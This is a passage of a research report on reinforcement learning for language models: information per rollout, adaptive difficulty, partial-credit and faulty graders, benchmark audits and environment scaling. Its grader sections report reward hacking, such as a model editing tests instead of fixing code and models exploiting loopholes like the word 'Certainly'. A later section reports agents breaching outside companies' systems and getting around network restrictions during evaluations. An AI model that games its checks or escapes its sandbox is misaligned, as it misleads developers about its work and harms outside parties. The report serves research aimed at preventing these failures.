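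Ord reaches a related conclusion by counting bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout was. It carries a full bit only if success and failure were equally likely. In general, the average is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 2%, the outcome of a rollout carries an average of H ≈ 0.14 bits. A success carries 5.6 bits, but 49 out of 50 attempts fail, and each failure carries only 0.03 bits because failure was almost certain. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the average drops to about 0.01 bits.

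In pretraining, a single token can convey at most about 16 bits, which is what it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A model that already knows which tokens are common can learn at most about 11 bits from each one, and a model that can also use the preceding text can learn perhaps three. Ord checks the last figure against a rough estimate of GPT-4's size. About a trillion parameters, at some 30 bits each, divided by about ten trillion training tokens gives three bits of storage per token.

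In RL, by contrast, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets its single bit of information, and a model working on software tasks that would take a person an hour or two may write a million. Ord concludes that RL on the longest tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 rollouts carry about nine bits in total. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the model has to write 640,000 tokens to get as much information as three tokens of pretraining text would supply.

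Two further points make the comparison look worse for RL. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that generating tokens sequentially takes much more processor time than processing existing text, because the processors spend much of that time moving data in and out of memory. *bits per sample*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that a model starting from a very low pass rate gets almost no information for most of its training. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of compute, going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes as much compute as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A rollout carries about as much information as a token of pretraining text only near the end of training. A developer can avoid much of this low-information phase by starting with easier tasks, which is a good reason to spend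 money on matching task difficulty to the model's ability.

The number of bits a model learns doesn't alone determine how much it improves, because some bits are more useful than others. Suppose a model can already use 16 methods on a type of problem, and one works far better than the rest. Identifying that method takes only four bits but could improve thousands of later answers, while four bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment would improve almost nothing. If only the number of bits mattered, RL would have had hardly any visible effect, yet it turned ordinary language models into reasoning models that are far better at mathematics and programming.

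Ord anticipates much of this. He grants that whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while much internet text has very little value. His figures are also upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. He still thinks a factor of a million is large enough to have a practical effect, and he suspects that it affects breadth. RL may make a model very good at what it practices but add little elsewhere, whereas pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen.

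The objection seems strong enough to rule out using bit counts to divide compute between pretraining and RL. The counts are more useful for comparing similar tasks. If two coding tasks take equally long and teach equally useful skills, a rollout on the one with a 50% pass rate carries about seven times as much information as one on the task with a 2% pass rate.

### Raising the difficulty as the model improves

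A task doesn't stay at 50% for long if training works. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested environments that become harder as the model improves. Each environment is a program that generates unlimited problems at an adjustable difficulty and checks the answers. In the sorting environment, for example, higher difficulty means a longer list of numbers.

Training starts at level 0. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest open level, the program opens the next one if at least 90% were correct. Problems come from the four highest open levels, so a model that has just reached level 10 practices on levels 7 to 10. With 16 rollouts per problem, as in this study, a problem with a 90% pass rate still produces both correct and incorrect answers about 81% of the time, so the program opens the next level before the old problems have become useless.

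Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed ranges of difficulty, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that practiced either sorting or multiplication:

| Difficulty | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Levels 0 to 1 | The model mastered everything, the share of useful problems fell to zero, and learning stalled |
| Levels 0 to 20 | Learning continued, but far fewer problems were useful than under the adaptive rule |
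| Levels 0 to 100 | Learning continued, again with far fewer useful problems |
| Adaptive | The share of useful problems stayed the highest |

They tested each model on 4,000 new problems from the environment it had trained in, spread over difficulty levels 0 to 20. This favored the model trained on that fixed range, but the adaptive version matched or beat it. The adaptive version also did better on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments.

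The widest range was a weak baseline. List length grows by about 10% per level, from three numbers at level 0 to about 20 at level 20 and more than 40,000 at level 100. The model could write at most 8,192 tokens per answer, so it could not finish the longest lists, however well it could sort. Levels 0 to 20 are a fairer comparison.

Zeng and colleagues then trained four models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest open level varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment covered all of these levels but consistently gave worse results. Where a model was still near level 0, most of that range was far too hard. The experiment therefore supports setting the difficulty separately for each environment, but it can't separate the benefit of doing so from the benefit of raising the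 difficulty over time.

These results qualify Khatri and colleagues' finding that the order of tasks mostly affects how fast a model learns, because task difficulty can also limit the final score. When the tasks are too easy, the model runs out of things to learn and more compute doesn't raise its score. When many are too hard, the model learns more slowly, but a developer with enough compute can train for longer.

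The method also needs an environment with a difficulty setting. A developer can easily make a list longer, but no setting makes a real software bug slightly harder to fix. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is harder to control in work such as creative writing or open-ended research, where no program can check the result. For such work, a developer has to collect tasks of varying difficulty and measure the model's pass rate on each.

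### Giving credit for partial success

A developer can also keep a hard task and change how the grader scores it. If eight attempts all fail but some get further than others, a grader that awards partial credit gives them different rewards, so the algorithm can again compare them. Several of Zeng and colleagues' environments do this. The sorting grader raises the share of numbers in the right place to the tenth power, so a list that is 90% correct earns about 0.35 and one that is half correct earns almost nothing.

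In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) used partial credit to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The tasks came from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, and required the model to write a program that trains a machine-learning system and makes predictions. Under the original scoring, a program that did everything else right but saved its predictions in the wrong place scored as low as one that couldn't load the data.

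The researchers had a second copy of the model insert print statements into each program, such as one that reports "loaded data" after the loading step. A program that failed completely scored −10, plus 0.1 for each completed step, up to seven steps. A program that produced valid predictions got its competition score instead, usually between −1 and 1. The researchers did not train this second copy, because a model that wrote its own print statements could have learned to print them without doing the work.

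After training, the small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, on 8 of 12 tasks. Claude received no additional training and worked through a program that let it try and refine many solutions. Yang and colleagues also tested partial credit separately and found that adding it to PPO improved the best solutions by about 22%. Some runs without partial credit never produced a valid solution. PPO does not compare attempts within a group, but it has much the same problem. If every attempt scores −10, its second network learns to predict −10, and no attempt scores better than predicted.

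The comparison with Claude is weaker evidence about partial credit than the 22% figure. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the small model for each task, usually for one to three days on eight processors, and counted its best result among 128 attempts. They also chose only tasks where the untrained model could already produce a correctly formatted submission, and they made other changes to the training. The study shows that a small model with a good grader and plenty of practice can outperform a much larger one on a particular task, but not that the small model became a better engineer in general.

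Partial credit could in principle also raise Ord's limit of one bit per rollout, since a score with many values can carry more information than a pass or a fail. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The effect of the credit's size depends on the algorithm. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the 0.1 for loading the data is tiny compared with the reward for a working program. But the usual version of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so if seven attempts score zero and one scores 0.1, that one gets the same advantage as if it had scored a full point. Training would then reinforce loading the data as strongly as it would reinforce solving the task.

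## What faulty graders do to training

The difficulty calculations all assumed that the grader was right, but graders make mistakes. The damage to training depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

Some graders reject correct work. A mathematics checker that compares text may mark "0.5" as wrong because the answer key has "1/2". Other graders accept wrong work more or less at random, for instance because the tests don't cover the function the model broke. A grader can also have a loophole that lets some feature of an answer earn a high score whether or not the model did the work. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down. Language models find similar shortcuts in software. Anthropic's Claude 3.7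 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code.

### Why random mistakes mostly slow learning

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty graders. For random mistakes, much depends on one number:

J = 1 − FP − FN

FP is the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and FN is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Suppose FP is 10% and FN is 20%. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of 0.8, and a wrong one earns 0.1. The algorithm learns from the gap between them, which is 0.7 instead of the 1 it would be with a perfect grader.

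Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but more weakly. A developer can compensate with more rollouts, because random errors cancel out as the sample grows. To keep the signal equally clear, the developer needs roughly 1/J² times as many rollouts, which is about twice as many at J = 0.7 and 25 times as many at J = 0.2. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers are rewarded more often than correct ones.

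Several experiments in the review fit this account. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers scored and correct ones did not. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from about 5% to 72% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. But Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

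At the same J, accepting wrong work also harms training more than rejecting correct work does. In a programming experiment with J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances. With an accurate grader, it scored 20.8.

Errors in an answer key are harder to average out because they recur on every attempt at the same question. In another study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with mistakes that the model tended to make. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

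Fixing wrongful rejections can add little training time. One method has a small second model recheck only the answers that the main checker rejected, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer. But a more accurate checker doesn't always help much. Another checker was far more accurate than a standard one on a fixed set of answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

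### How a loophole takes over

Suppose a model works honestly on 90% of its attempts at a task and succeeds on 20% of those. On the other 10% it tries a hack, which the grader accepts 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.27, so the average advantage is −0.07 for an honest attempt and +0.63 for a hacking attempt. Training therefore makes the hack more common and honest work less common, even though it still reinforces the honest attempts that succeed.

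To see how quickly this can happen, assume for simplicity that each round of training makes the two approaches more or less common in proportion to their average reward, and that the model gets no better at honest work.

| Round of training | Attempts that use the hack | Pass rate according to the grader | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 27% | 18% |
| 1 | 33% | 43% | 13% |
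| 2 | 69% | 68% | 6% |
| 3 | 91% | 84% | 2% |

A developer who looks only at the grader's pass rate would think that the run was going very well.

More compute makes this worse because it allows more rounds of training and makes the model more likely to come across a rare hack. If a hack turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including it, while a run of a million attempts will include it about 100 times.

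A hack has more of an advantage on hard tasks. If the model in the example could already solve 95% of the tasks honestly, the hack would earn less reward than honest work and would gradually disappear. A developer who makes tasks harder therefore also needs to make the graders more robust.

### Experiments with deliberately broken graders

The most careful test of these ideas is *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), from ETH Zurich. Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. They chose this task because a program can always compute the right answer, which let them add one fault at a time to a perfect grader and still measure the model's real skill. The table gives the percentage of new problems that two of the models solved after 500 training steps.

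| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Always right | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
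| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors usually lowered scores by a few points, although OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped by more than 13 when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. Consistent rejections did little harm because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

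The loopholes had much larger effects. With the "Certainly" loophole, the models began their answers with that word but still mostly reasoned correctly. Once nearly every attempt earned full marks, progress stopped, as it does on tasks that are too easy. The near-miss grader caused the same problem within about 50 steps. Rewarding "python" did far more damage, because the models wrote something that looked like a Python program and then made up its output, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers.

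Egashira and colleagues conclude that longer training cannot reliably overcome such errors. A grader's initial error rate also does not predict the damage. When the researchers narrowed the near-miss loophole so that the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because training pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

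One instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so it never found the loophole and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. The base models also stopped exploiting the loophole when it worked only half the time. They could learn to solve more than 80% of the problems, so honest arithmetic probably soon earned reward more often. A developer may therefore not need to close a loophole completely, at least when the honest task is easy enough to learn.

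Using a perfect grader on every tenth training step was enough to keep some runs from leveling off, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. The study used artificial faults and a narrow task, but a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same general pattern.

Graders can fail just as badly when researchers have not deliberately broken them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model judged the answers and tended to approve any that began like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

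The loophole can also be outside the tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix software bugs. The program that passed the model's commands to the sandbox helped it recover from malformed ones, and an attempt that recovered could still earn full reward. Training thus reinforced malformed commands, and the run collapsed. A first fix delayed the collapse but missed some malformed commands, because the software corrected them before checking them. The collapses stopped only after Liu and colleagues also checked the model's raw output.

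Developers have made some progress against reward hacking. According to Patel and AJ, Anthropic reduced it significantly in Claude 4 by improving environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring training. Barber and Denain also found that models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

### How common faults are in carefully made tasks

Benchmarks offer some of the best evidence on how often tasks are faulty, because outsiders can inspect them. Three engineers independently reviewed each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

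In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a model that fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one.

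OpenAI deliberately chose problems that o3, a strong model, often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were flawed, which is 16% of the full set even if all the others were sound. This selection also tends to find graders that reject correct work and miss those that accept wrong work, which would mostly be among the problems that o3 appeared to solve.

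OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Reviewers found overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements or misled the model, and tests loose enough to accept incomplete work. The agents identified loose tests as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

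These are benchmarks, so they only suggest how many faults training sets contain. Training sets could have more faults, because developers need so many tasks that they take less care over each one, or fewer, because developers discard bad tasks during training. A training task with the first kind of flaw might also reward the wrong skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it used memorized details of the software's later release.

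Liu and colleagues did a similar audit of some public training sets, starting with 17,861 software tasks that had passed the usual check, which requires the tests to fail before the reference fix and pass after it. They had an AI agent write plausible but wrong fixes and ran them against the tests. For 30% of the tasks, a wrong fix earned full reward.

Actual training data contained far fewer wrong fixes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined accepted attempts from three public datasets and estimated that 6.9%, 5.4% and 2.3% were wrong. AI models made the final judgments, with no human check, and in the first two datasets Rajan counted only attempts that differed from the reference fix. The gap between these rates and the 30% from Liu and colleagues makes sense because a test suite can accept wrong fixes that a model rarely produces, though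 RL might make the model produce them more often. Checking test suites for this flaw takes skilled labor. Rajan reports that engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of SWE-bench Pro's tasks.

### Whether ordinary faults hold models back

Loose tests don't always do measurable harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment, trained models on short Python problems with either the original, looser tests or a stricter set. It kept the model, tasks and compute the same, ran each version five times and repeated the comparison in three model families. The loose tests raised scores during training by about eight points, but the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on held-out tests. Training for twice as long did not make wrongly accepted answers more common.

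About half of those answers were genuinely wrong, but the models had made the same mistakes before training. The tests seem to have had scattered gaps that no simple trick could exploit across many problems. This is good evidence that not every faulty test is a disaster, although the problems were much simpler than the repository work developers now care about.

Better graders help modestly on larger software tasks. Liu and colleagues trained their model on 3,606 tasks with the original descriptions and tests, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. Training instead on carefully filtered and repaired tasks from three collections brought it to 65.0%. On the original version of SWE-bench Pro, the model scored 38.3% after either run. The two runs used different collections, so better graders may not account for the whole three-point difference on SWE-bench Verified.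 When Liu and colleagues changed only the training data, both filtering and stronger tests improved results on new problems. Stronger tests also lowered scores during training, which a developer could easily mistake for a setback.

### Models that improve on random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards are random, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the view that grader quality is crucial. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore required no information about which answers were right.

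The result did not carry over well to Llama and OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and also found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually harmed it. Even for Qwen, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination, because Qwen had probably seen the benchmark during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text exactly for more than half of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for fewer than 4%. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable improvement. Training with random rewards might therefore help the model retrieve answers it had already memorized.

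Another possible explanation, from the researchers who first reported the effect, is that clipping favors whatever the model already tends to do. Clipping limits how much a single update can change the probability of a token. Qwen already tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which works well on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that clipping carries too little signal to explain the gains, and that the data it used for training did not overlap with Qwen's. It proposes that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

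Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that none of these explanations is complete. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out memorized answers as the whole cause. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points before RL, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average with one set of attempts, and the earlier version gained 2.9. With another set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points. Because the training data was identical, the difference must come partly from the model. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had most of the relevant skill and that training only prompted it to use that skill. However, results varied enormously between runs, so their most striking scores come from the luckiest runs.

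An improvement on a familiar benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the grader was good, since random rewards can produce one too. The random-reward results don't show that a developer can do without good graders, because correct rewards still worked better. They are also little help in understanding loopholes, because a random reward gives the model no trick to learn. But they do cast some doubt on the reassuring experiments with noisy graders. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, mostly on mathematics and rarely with more than 32 billion parameters.

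### When reward hacking spreads and training has to stop

A model that learns to cheat on some tasks in training may also cheat on others. Rajan cites research in which reward hacking in realistic coding environments led to wider misbehavior. A developer therefore has a reason to fix even loopholes that barely affect benchmark scores.

An environment with a good grader can still be unsafe if it fails to contain the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI then paused for two weeks all RL training intended for deployment and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until August 28. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security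 efforts* (August 2026), it reported pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), linked the decision to an agent that had got around a network restriction during a training run, but the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer. In either case, OpenAI could not safely use some of its training compute as planned. The companies may have used the idle processors for other work, so we can't tell how much compute they lost from the length of the pauses.

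## More kinds of environment compared with more training on the same ones

When a model stops improving on its current tasks, a developer can keep training on them, write more tasks of the same kind, or build new kinds of environment. Several research teams have compared these options by changing how varied the environments are while keeping the amount of training roughly the same. One team also compared new environments with a much longer run on the old data, which comes closer to testing the middle claim than experiments on difficulty or grading do.

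### What counts as a new environment

Researchers use the phrase "environment scaling" loosely. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three activities that go by that name:

- Trajectory scaling means collecting more attempts at the same tasks.
- Task scaling means adding goals, constraints or starting conditions while the rules of the setting stay the same.
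- Environment scaling means changing the rules: which actions the model can take, what those actions do, what the model sees, or what feedback it gets.

If a model is trained in a simulated spreadsheet program, a hundred more attempts at the same revenue table would be trajectory scaling, and adding a task such as making a chart would be task scaling. A database program with different commands would be a new environment.

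Zhang and colleagues write an environment as E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y). S is the set of possible states, A is the actions open to the model, and T is the way each action changes the state. O is the set of possible observations, Ω determines what the model observes in each state, and Y is the feedback, such as a score or a test result. To decide whether two environments really differ, they compare what a model would experience in each:

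d(E, E′) = max over π of D( P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′) )

Here π is a way of acting, z is the resulting record of observations, actions and feedback, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If d is zero, no way of acting reveals a difference, so the two environments count as one even if programmers wrote them separately. The formula doesn't specify how large d must be before a difference is worth training on. For a model that reads the screen, changing a website's background color would be enough to make d greater than zero.

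The paper's case for environment scaling is conceptual. Training on more tasks in one environment improves a model's results there, but doesn't guarantee that the skill will carry over when the rules change. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish how much a new environment adds in practice.

### Training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments

Zeng and colleagues, who devised the rule for raising difficulty as a model improves, also built 400 environments by hand, drawing on programming contests, mathematical operations, classic algorithms and logic puzzles. The program behind each environment has an easier task than the model because it can run code, which the model cannot, and because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, one program generates a function, computes its derivative and gives the model only the derivative to integrate. It grades the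 answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original derivative, so it never has to solve an integral.

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments at random for testing. From the rest they formed four training sets, each containing all the smaller ones. The last column of the table shows roughly how a run of 400 steps, with 128 problems per step, divides those problems among the environments.

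| Environments | What the set contains | Problems per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication | 51,200 |
| 4 | Also division, sorting and a number game | 12,800 |
| 16 | Also 12 others, such as finding the shortest path through a network | 3,200 |
| 256 | Also 240 others | 200 |

On each set, they trained the four models from their difficulty experiments, using identical settings, and then tested them on the held-out environments. All four models did better when trained on more environments.

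This design separates variety from quantity unusually well. The multiplication environment can generate unlimited problems, and the difficulty rule keeps making them harder, so a model trained only on multiplication never ran out of fresh problems at a suitable level. It also got as many weight updates as the model trained on 256 environments. A shortage of problems or training steps therefore can't explain why it did worse. Plentiful training on one environment didn't make up for the lack of variety, at least when the test consisted of unfamiliar kinds of problem.

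It is harder to say how broad a skill the models gained, because many held-out environments have a close relative in the largest training set. For instance, the test includes sorting with two stacks and skyscraper puzzles, while the training set includes sorting with one stack and a variant of skyscraper puzzles. A larger set is more likely to contain a relative of any given test environment, so part of the improvement may come from training on neighboring problems rather than from better general reasoning. That would still be useful to a developer, but it would mean that new environments help mainly with similar work. Also, the only environment the researchers tried alone was multiplication, which may be unusually poor preparation for logic puzzles.

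Zeng and colleagues see a precedent in Procgen, a collection of video games that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. A program generates the levels of each game, so researchers can control how many levels an agent practices on. Agents trained on a few levels learned to play those levels but did badly on new ones, and the gap shrank as the number of training levels grew. Starpilot, the space shooter in the compute experiments by Zheng and colleagues, is one of these games.

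The parallel is imperfect because the Procgen experiment varied the levels within a game, whereas Zeng and colleagues varied the kind of environment, which is more like changing the game itself. An agent trained on unlimited levels of one Procgen game is in the same position as the model that practiced only multiplication. The Procgen experiment showed that such an agent can handle new levels of that game, and the newer experiment tests what happens when the kind of environment changes too.

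### New environments against more hours on the old data

The most striking comparison with compute uses ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the previous experiment. Its developers had already trained it with RL for more than 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, using about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic, science and following instructions. It had largely stopped improving on these problems. Zeng and colleagues trained it further on all 400 of their environments and compared it with a version that had continued training on the old problems.

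| | 400 new environments | More training on the old data |
|---|---|---|
| Additional GPU-hours | About 1,100 | About 3,600 |
| Average gain on six benchmarks | 3.37 points | 0.49 points |
| Gain per 1,000 GPU-hours | 3.1 points | 0.14 points |

Four of the benchmarks test mathematics, one tests programming and one tests logical reasoning. Training on the new environments produced about seven times the gain of more training on the same ones, with less than a third of the compute. That is more than 20 times the gain per GPU-hour.

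That ratio would be a poor guide to other training runs. Zeng and colleagues deliberately started from a model that had exhausted its data, the point at which more of the same data should help least. The model had presumably learned a great deal from that data over the previous 20,000 hours, so a comparison that began earlier would probably have been much closer.

Besides being more varied, the new environments supplied fresh problems and adjusted their difficulty, while the old dataset did neither. A different team produced the version that continued training on the old data, so other training settings may also have differed. We therefore can't tell how much the model would have gained from another 136,000 problems of the familiar types.

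Zeng and colleagues also compared their environments only with longer training, not with the longer answers, bigger batches or larger models that raised the ceiling for Khatri and colleagues. The model Zeng and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a developer with more compute might have trained a bigger one instead.

The GPU-hours also leave out the labor of building 400 environments. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the two runs cost about $2,200 and $7,200. If each environment took an engineer only two hours, at $50 an hour, the labor would cost $40,000. These prices are illustrative, but the environments could easily have cost more than all the compute in the comparison. A developer would recover the expense by reusing the environments for any number of later models.

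The researchers also ran a comparison starting from a model that was not exhausted, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned from worked examples but had no RL training in reasoning. They trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, with the same settings and number of steps. The copy trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average.

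That copy did better in programming and logic, which is unsurprising because the other copy practiced only mathematics. Puzzles and algorithm exercises also gave better results on two mathematics benchmarks, OlympiadBench and OMEGA-500, which is more informative. On the AIME competitions the two copies did about equally well, although the best score from the environments was roughly one point higher. As before, the environments adjusted their difficulty and the mathematics problems did not, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

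Building DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours, more than 100 times the 1,100 GPU-hours used for the training run. Zeng and colleagues describe their environments as far cheaper to build, but that comparison leaves out the value of their own time.

### Four kinds of programming problem

In programming, adding more similar problems can also help surprisingly little. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25,000 and on 81,000 real problems from programming contests. Progress leveled off early in both cases, and the larger set did not bring a proportional gain.

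They then tested whether different kinds of problem would help more. A larger model wrote synthetic problems for four environments:

- In induction, the model writes a program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs. Hidden examples test the result.
- In abduction, it sees a program and an output, and has to find an input that produces that output.
- In deduction, it sees a program and an input, and has to predict the output.
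- In fuzzing, it sees a program and a test, and has to find a valid input that makes the test fail.

One copy of the model trained on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems from each of the four environments. The total number of problems was the same, so the second copy had less practice at writing programs. The researchers also compared the four environments with the 25,000 real problems. They published learning curves and described the differences in words, so the table gives only the direction of each result.

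| Test of the model trained on four environments | Compared with induction only | Compared with real contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved on the first attempt | Slightly worse | About the same |
| Programming problems solved at least once in ten attempts | Better | Better |
| Mathematics problems | Better | Better |

The programming test was LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results. Training on the four environments worked better than training on the real problems in mathematics, and in programming when the model had ten attempts at each problem. Sancaktar and colleagues again emphasize these two gains.

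A developer who wants contest solutions on the first attempt would thus have little reason, apart from cost, to prefer the four environments to real problems. Variety helped on other measures. Results over ten attempts improved, perhaps because varied practice left the model with more approaches to try. RL tends to make a model's answers more alike, and Sancaktar and colleagues saw this happen during their runs. The model that trained only on induction also overfit to easy problems and did worse on medium ones, which training on all four environments avoided.

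Another possible explanation for the mathematics result is that one or two of the environments happened to teach the right skill and variety itself contributed little. Predicting a program's output, for example, requires careful step-by-step calculation, which is closer to mathematics than writing a program from a description is. Testing this explanation would require training a separate copy on each environment alone, but the researchers did this only for induction.

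Adding 20,000 synthetic induction problems to the 25,000 real ones, without training for longer, gave better results than training on the 81,000 real problems on every part of LiveCodeBench except the medium problems. Sancaktar and colleagues count this as a gain from variety because the induction problems have a different format from contest problems. In mathematics, however, the Qwen3 model did no better with the mixture and sometimes did slightly worse.

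They repeated the experiment with mixed problems on Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and again saw improvement in programming and also in mathematics. This suggests that adding synthetic problems helps a larger model too, but the researchers did not test the four environments at that size. They also trained their models to answer without first writing out long reasoning, whereas developers now buy most environments for reasoning models.

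### Changing the software around the model

A developer can also vary an environment by keeping the same tasks and changing the harness, the software through which a model works on a computer. The harness gives the model instructions, passes its commands to the tools, returns the results and manages its limited memory. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses. Training through a single harness may teach a model habits that fail in another.

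In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided the harness into five components and had a language model write two alternatives to each. One alternative gives the tools meaningless names and adds useless tools as distractions. Others surround the results with irrelevant technical details, summarize the earlier part of the work to save space, or require the model to plan before acting. With three versions of each component, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses.

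Bai and colleagues chose 18 of these for training, using a method from the statistics of experimental design. Any two components can combine in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, and the researchers wanted each combination to occur equally often. If each occurs λ times, the set must contain:

N = 9λ

The Rao bound also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses for five components with three versions each. The smallest multiple of 9 that meets this requirement is 18. Every pair of versions from two different components then occurs exactly twice, although the model encounters only 18 of the 243 possible harnesses.

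They trained two Qwen3 models on the same 13,500 office and computer tasks, either through the original harness alone or through the 18 harnesses. One model has 4 billion parameters, and the other has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion per token. The table shows the average percentage score on three benchmarks. Half of the score comes from 18 unfamiliar combinations of components and half from Claude Code, which neither model had used in training.

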